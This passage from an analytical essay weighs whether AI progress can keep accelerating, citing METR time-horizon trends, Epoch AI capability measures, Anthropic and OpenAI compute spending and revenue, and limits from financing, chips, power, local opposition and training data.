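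METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This is stronger evidence than a competition involving one small model, because METR examined real research at a frontier lab. But Anthropic's experimental compute may have been growing throughout the period, as it has across the industry, so the assessment couldn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

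Jaffe and Sherburn extend Cunningham's condition to include improvements in research judgement. On TasteVal, each ECI point made experimental compute go about 15% further. If that rate also applied at frontier labs and AI directed every experiment, with no money going to human researchers, acceleration would sustain itself under most of Cunningham's assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration couldn't sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Experiments probably took around 60% at OpenAI in 2024, if compute made up two thirds of research spending and experiments used 90% of that compute.

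## Can AI companies go on buying progress?

If AI companies made fast progress up to 2024 mainly by paying for bigger training runs, as Sutskever suggested, progress should slow once bigger runs stop helping or become too expensive. The year 2025 was an early test, because training compute hardly grew that year, according to Anson Ho. Progress did not slow, and on most measures it sped up.

### Progress since 2024

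Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, METR's time horizons, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The first three have risen faster than their earlier trends. A separate line for reasoning models fit the data best, starting higher than the line for other models and rising two to three times as fast.

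A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) reported that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which raises yearly growth from just over threefold to about tenfold. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

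These measurements are rough. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. But if the underlying trend had not changed, measurement error would have to inflate the results by a further factor of three every year.

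Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, so nobody can say whether ability itself is speeding up. This is the wheat-field problem again, and a fair warning against reading too much into the shape of a curve. But predictions of a slowdown were usually about these same benchmarks, and those predictions have failed.

The gains are also uneven. Three of Epoch AI's measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies haven't trained them for. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system has managed since spring 2026. The shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. Models have become better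 at such messy work, but Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether they are improving at it more slowly than at programming.

### What did the companies buy instead?

If models improved in 2025 without much more training compute, the gains must have come from somewhere else. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models brought several changes within a few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Models also began to write out their reasoning, and companies spent more compute on each answer. Better training data probably helped too.

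However, companies kept buying compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million during 2025. If the largest training runs hardly grew, the extra compute went into experiments, smaller training runs and answering users. Experiments and reinforcement learning can both improve models, so companies may have been buying progress through these instead of through larger training runs.

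Bigger models also still seem to help. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company's version of the ECI rose as much in three months as it normally did in six. Wiblin thinks this was because the model was much larger than its predecessors, perhaps five times, though he has only rumours to go on. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier pace. METR later assessed Anthropic and found an acceleration that growth in training compute couldn't explain, so size is unlikely to be the only cause.

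### Spending and revenue

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Both companies' revenue has grown even faster. The table shows You and Bye's (2026) estimates of their combined annualized revenue, from *An update on AI's most important number*.

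| Date | Combined revenue, annual rate | Growth per year until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | – |

The last growth rate is somewhat too high. Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, so the total rises whenever Anthropic gains market share.

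Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even 47% a quarter is more than fourfold a year, slightly faster than the growth of its compute spending. But compute cost nearly 60% of revenue, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company blames the loss mainly on compute it bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. This short-term compute cost $5 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

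Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. At its current rate of about $40 billion a year, that would take 22 years. If its revenue doubled every year and compute kept taking the same share, it would take about four. So Anthropic's plans don't require revenue to keep growing fourfold, but they would go badly wrong if growth stopped.

### Will revenue keep paying for compute?

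Optimists can point out that Anthropic now makes money on what it sells, which can pay for research. According to figures cited by Wiblin, its gross margin on running models (the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers) rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic still expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, it made a margin of 15%, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges.

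New abilities have also brought in new customers. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold after it launched ChatGPT, and another surge began in late 2025, when coding agents became reliable enough to use. You and Bye think revenue could keep growing quickly if each such advance attracts new buyers. Revenue from better models would then pay for more compute, which would help produce even better models.

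The pessimistic view is that the coding boom will fade as the ChatGPT boom did. After the surge of 2023, OpenAI's growth fell to threefold in 2024, and eventually most companies that want AI will have it. Some customers already doubt that it is worth the price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Competition is also pushing down prices. Cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

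The Bain survey is weak evidence of a coming collapse. It counts only lower costs as a benefit, and Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter after Axios reported the survey. The size of the investment is a bigger worry. Wiblin estimates that the industry is investing about $600 billion in AI in 2026 and would need about $600 billion of revenue a year to earn a good return on it. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of just over $200 billion by the end of the year. That would have to triple again to reach $600 billion, and investment is still rising.

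### How long could spending grow this fast?

Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry's investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of American output. That implies an output of roughly $33 trillion. If spending starts at X, grows by a factor of m every year, and output stays the same, the number of years until spending reaches a target T is

$$t = \frac{\ln(T/X)}{\ln m}$$

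Anthropic spends $40 billion a year on compute. This spending would have to grow 83-fold to reach $3.3 trillion, a tenth of American output. If it quadrupled every year, that would take 3.2 years (ln 83 / ln 4).

| Spending | Yearly amount | Growth per year | Years to 3% of US output | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute | $40 billion | 4-fold | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic's compute | $40 billion | 3-fold | 2.9 | 4.0 |
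| Whole industry's investment | $1 trillion | 4-fold | already there | 0.9 |
| Whole industry's investment | $1 trillion | 3-fold | already there | 1.1 |
| Whole industry's investment | $1 trillion | 1.7-fold | already there | 2.3 |

On these assumptions, one company would be spending a tenth of American output by late 2029 or 2030. Ordinary economic growth would delay that by a few months at most. Spending could reach that level only if AI had made the economy grow far faster than it does now. The comparison with American output is only meant to show scale, since some of the spending happens elsewhere. The last row uses the rate at which the largest cloud companies have actually been raising their investment, about 70% a year.

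Leading labs can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and their compute could then grow only as fast as the total.

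### Who lends the money?

Lenders could stop the growth in spending long before it reached a tenth of economic output, but so far they have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, whose revenue was below $9 billion a year when it announced the project. Anthropic's chip supplier, Broadcom, guarantees $30 billion of this debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed part but asked for 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because that debt would be repaid last.

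Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for projects of this size, but Anthropic's commitments are about 18 times larger. The guarantees also concentrate the risk. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a major customer and could owe lenders up to $29 billion at the same time.

The cloud companies that own most of the data centres have less room than before to increase their spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that their investment will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed that, from the third quarter of 2026, five of them were on course to invest more than their operations bring in. They would increasingly have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or new shareholders. An article in The Information already calls capital, rather than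 compute, the main bottleneck, though the article introduces a panel of executives whose companies rent out AI chips and need to raise money for those chips.

### Chips

Money buys less compute when chips are scarce. The price of computing had been falling about 30% a year for a decade. But according to Wiblin, renting an H100, a chip that came out in 2022, cost 50% more in July 2026 than in December 2025. He attributes the increase to demand growing faster than supply. The number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing only about 20% a year.

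Chipmakers have sold much more computing power by improving their designs. The total computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much more slowly than compute at OpenAI and Anthropic. Memory is another constraint, and now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

Research also competes with customers for these chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows roughly tenfold. The second figure comes from total traffic at Google and other providers, which is weak evidence of the size of the models involved. But if customers bid up the price of chips, every experiment becomes more expensive, even for a lab that owns its chips, because it could rent them out or use them to serve customers instead.

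### Electricity and local opposition

OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach about 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029. That is nearly as much as the 156 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that McKinsey, a consultancy, projects all AI work worldwide will need in 2030. OpenAI expects slower growth, to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

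Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, puts the cost at as much as $50 billion. A company also needs a site with permits and a large connection to the grid, which it can't get quickly just by spending more. Anthropic's project uses five sites, most with different developers, partly so that construction can happen in several places at once.

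Local opposition makes data-centre sites harder to find. By CNBC's count, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) that they sided against the data centres in nearly every case. Companies can build elsewhere, so these votes are more likely to cause delays and higher costs than to set a firm limit on how much companies can build.

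### Text to train on

By Hoffmann's rule, training text should grow with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a company has to double its text every year, and needs 32 times as much after five years. People don't write new text nearly that fast. The LessWrong discussion *we run out of data in 2028-2031* gives one estimate of when the supply will run out.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models suggest what happens when models grow but their training text doesn't. Meta trained the small, medium and large versions on the same text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the models' time horizons rose with compute, but less steeply at the top. Much of this flattening disappeared when they corrected for the imbalance between model size and text. So companies could keep making models bigger without more text,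 but they would get less improvement for their money.

Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem of running out of text, because a model can practise on tasks instead of reading. It works best when a computer can mark each attempt within seconds. Someone who runs a shop may wait months to learn whether a decision was good, so a model training for this kind of work could run short of feedback even if there is enough text.

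### What would happen if compute grew more slowly?

Whitfill and his co-authors assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency improves only through experimental compute. If g stands for a growth rate, Y for the time horizon, C for training compute and E for experimental compute, their model settles down to

$$g_Y = \gamma \, (g_C + r \, g_E)$$

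Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when effective compute grows 1%. They estimate it at 0.454, using the Llama models and a Chinese family called Qwen 2.5. If r is 0.95, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, and both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, time horizons double about every seven months, which matches the trend METR first reported. If compute only doubled every year, time horizons would double about every 14 months.

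They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. If the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, the delay is seven years, because models reach that harder milestone later and more of the progress toward it happens during the slowdown. Letting researchers contribute as well as compute hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

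The proportional link between compute and time horizons has not held up well since. For time horizons to double every 3.6 months, the formula requires compute to grow about 14-fold a year, far faster than it has grown at OpenAI or Anthropic. One explanation is that companies moved compute into reinforcement learning, which had used little of it before. That would give a temporary boost, since reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep rising. Another is that AI systems have begun to speed up research, which the model rules out by assumption.

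The forecast dates are therefore too late, at least for the 50% success rate. METR counts a month as about 167 working hours, which is roughly two and a half doublings above 27 hours. At the current pace, models would reach month-long tasks around September 2027. If the pace halved immediately, they would reach them in mid-2028. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections starts too late to delay this if the current pace continues, but it could still delay longer tasks and more reliable performance by years.
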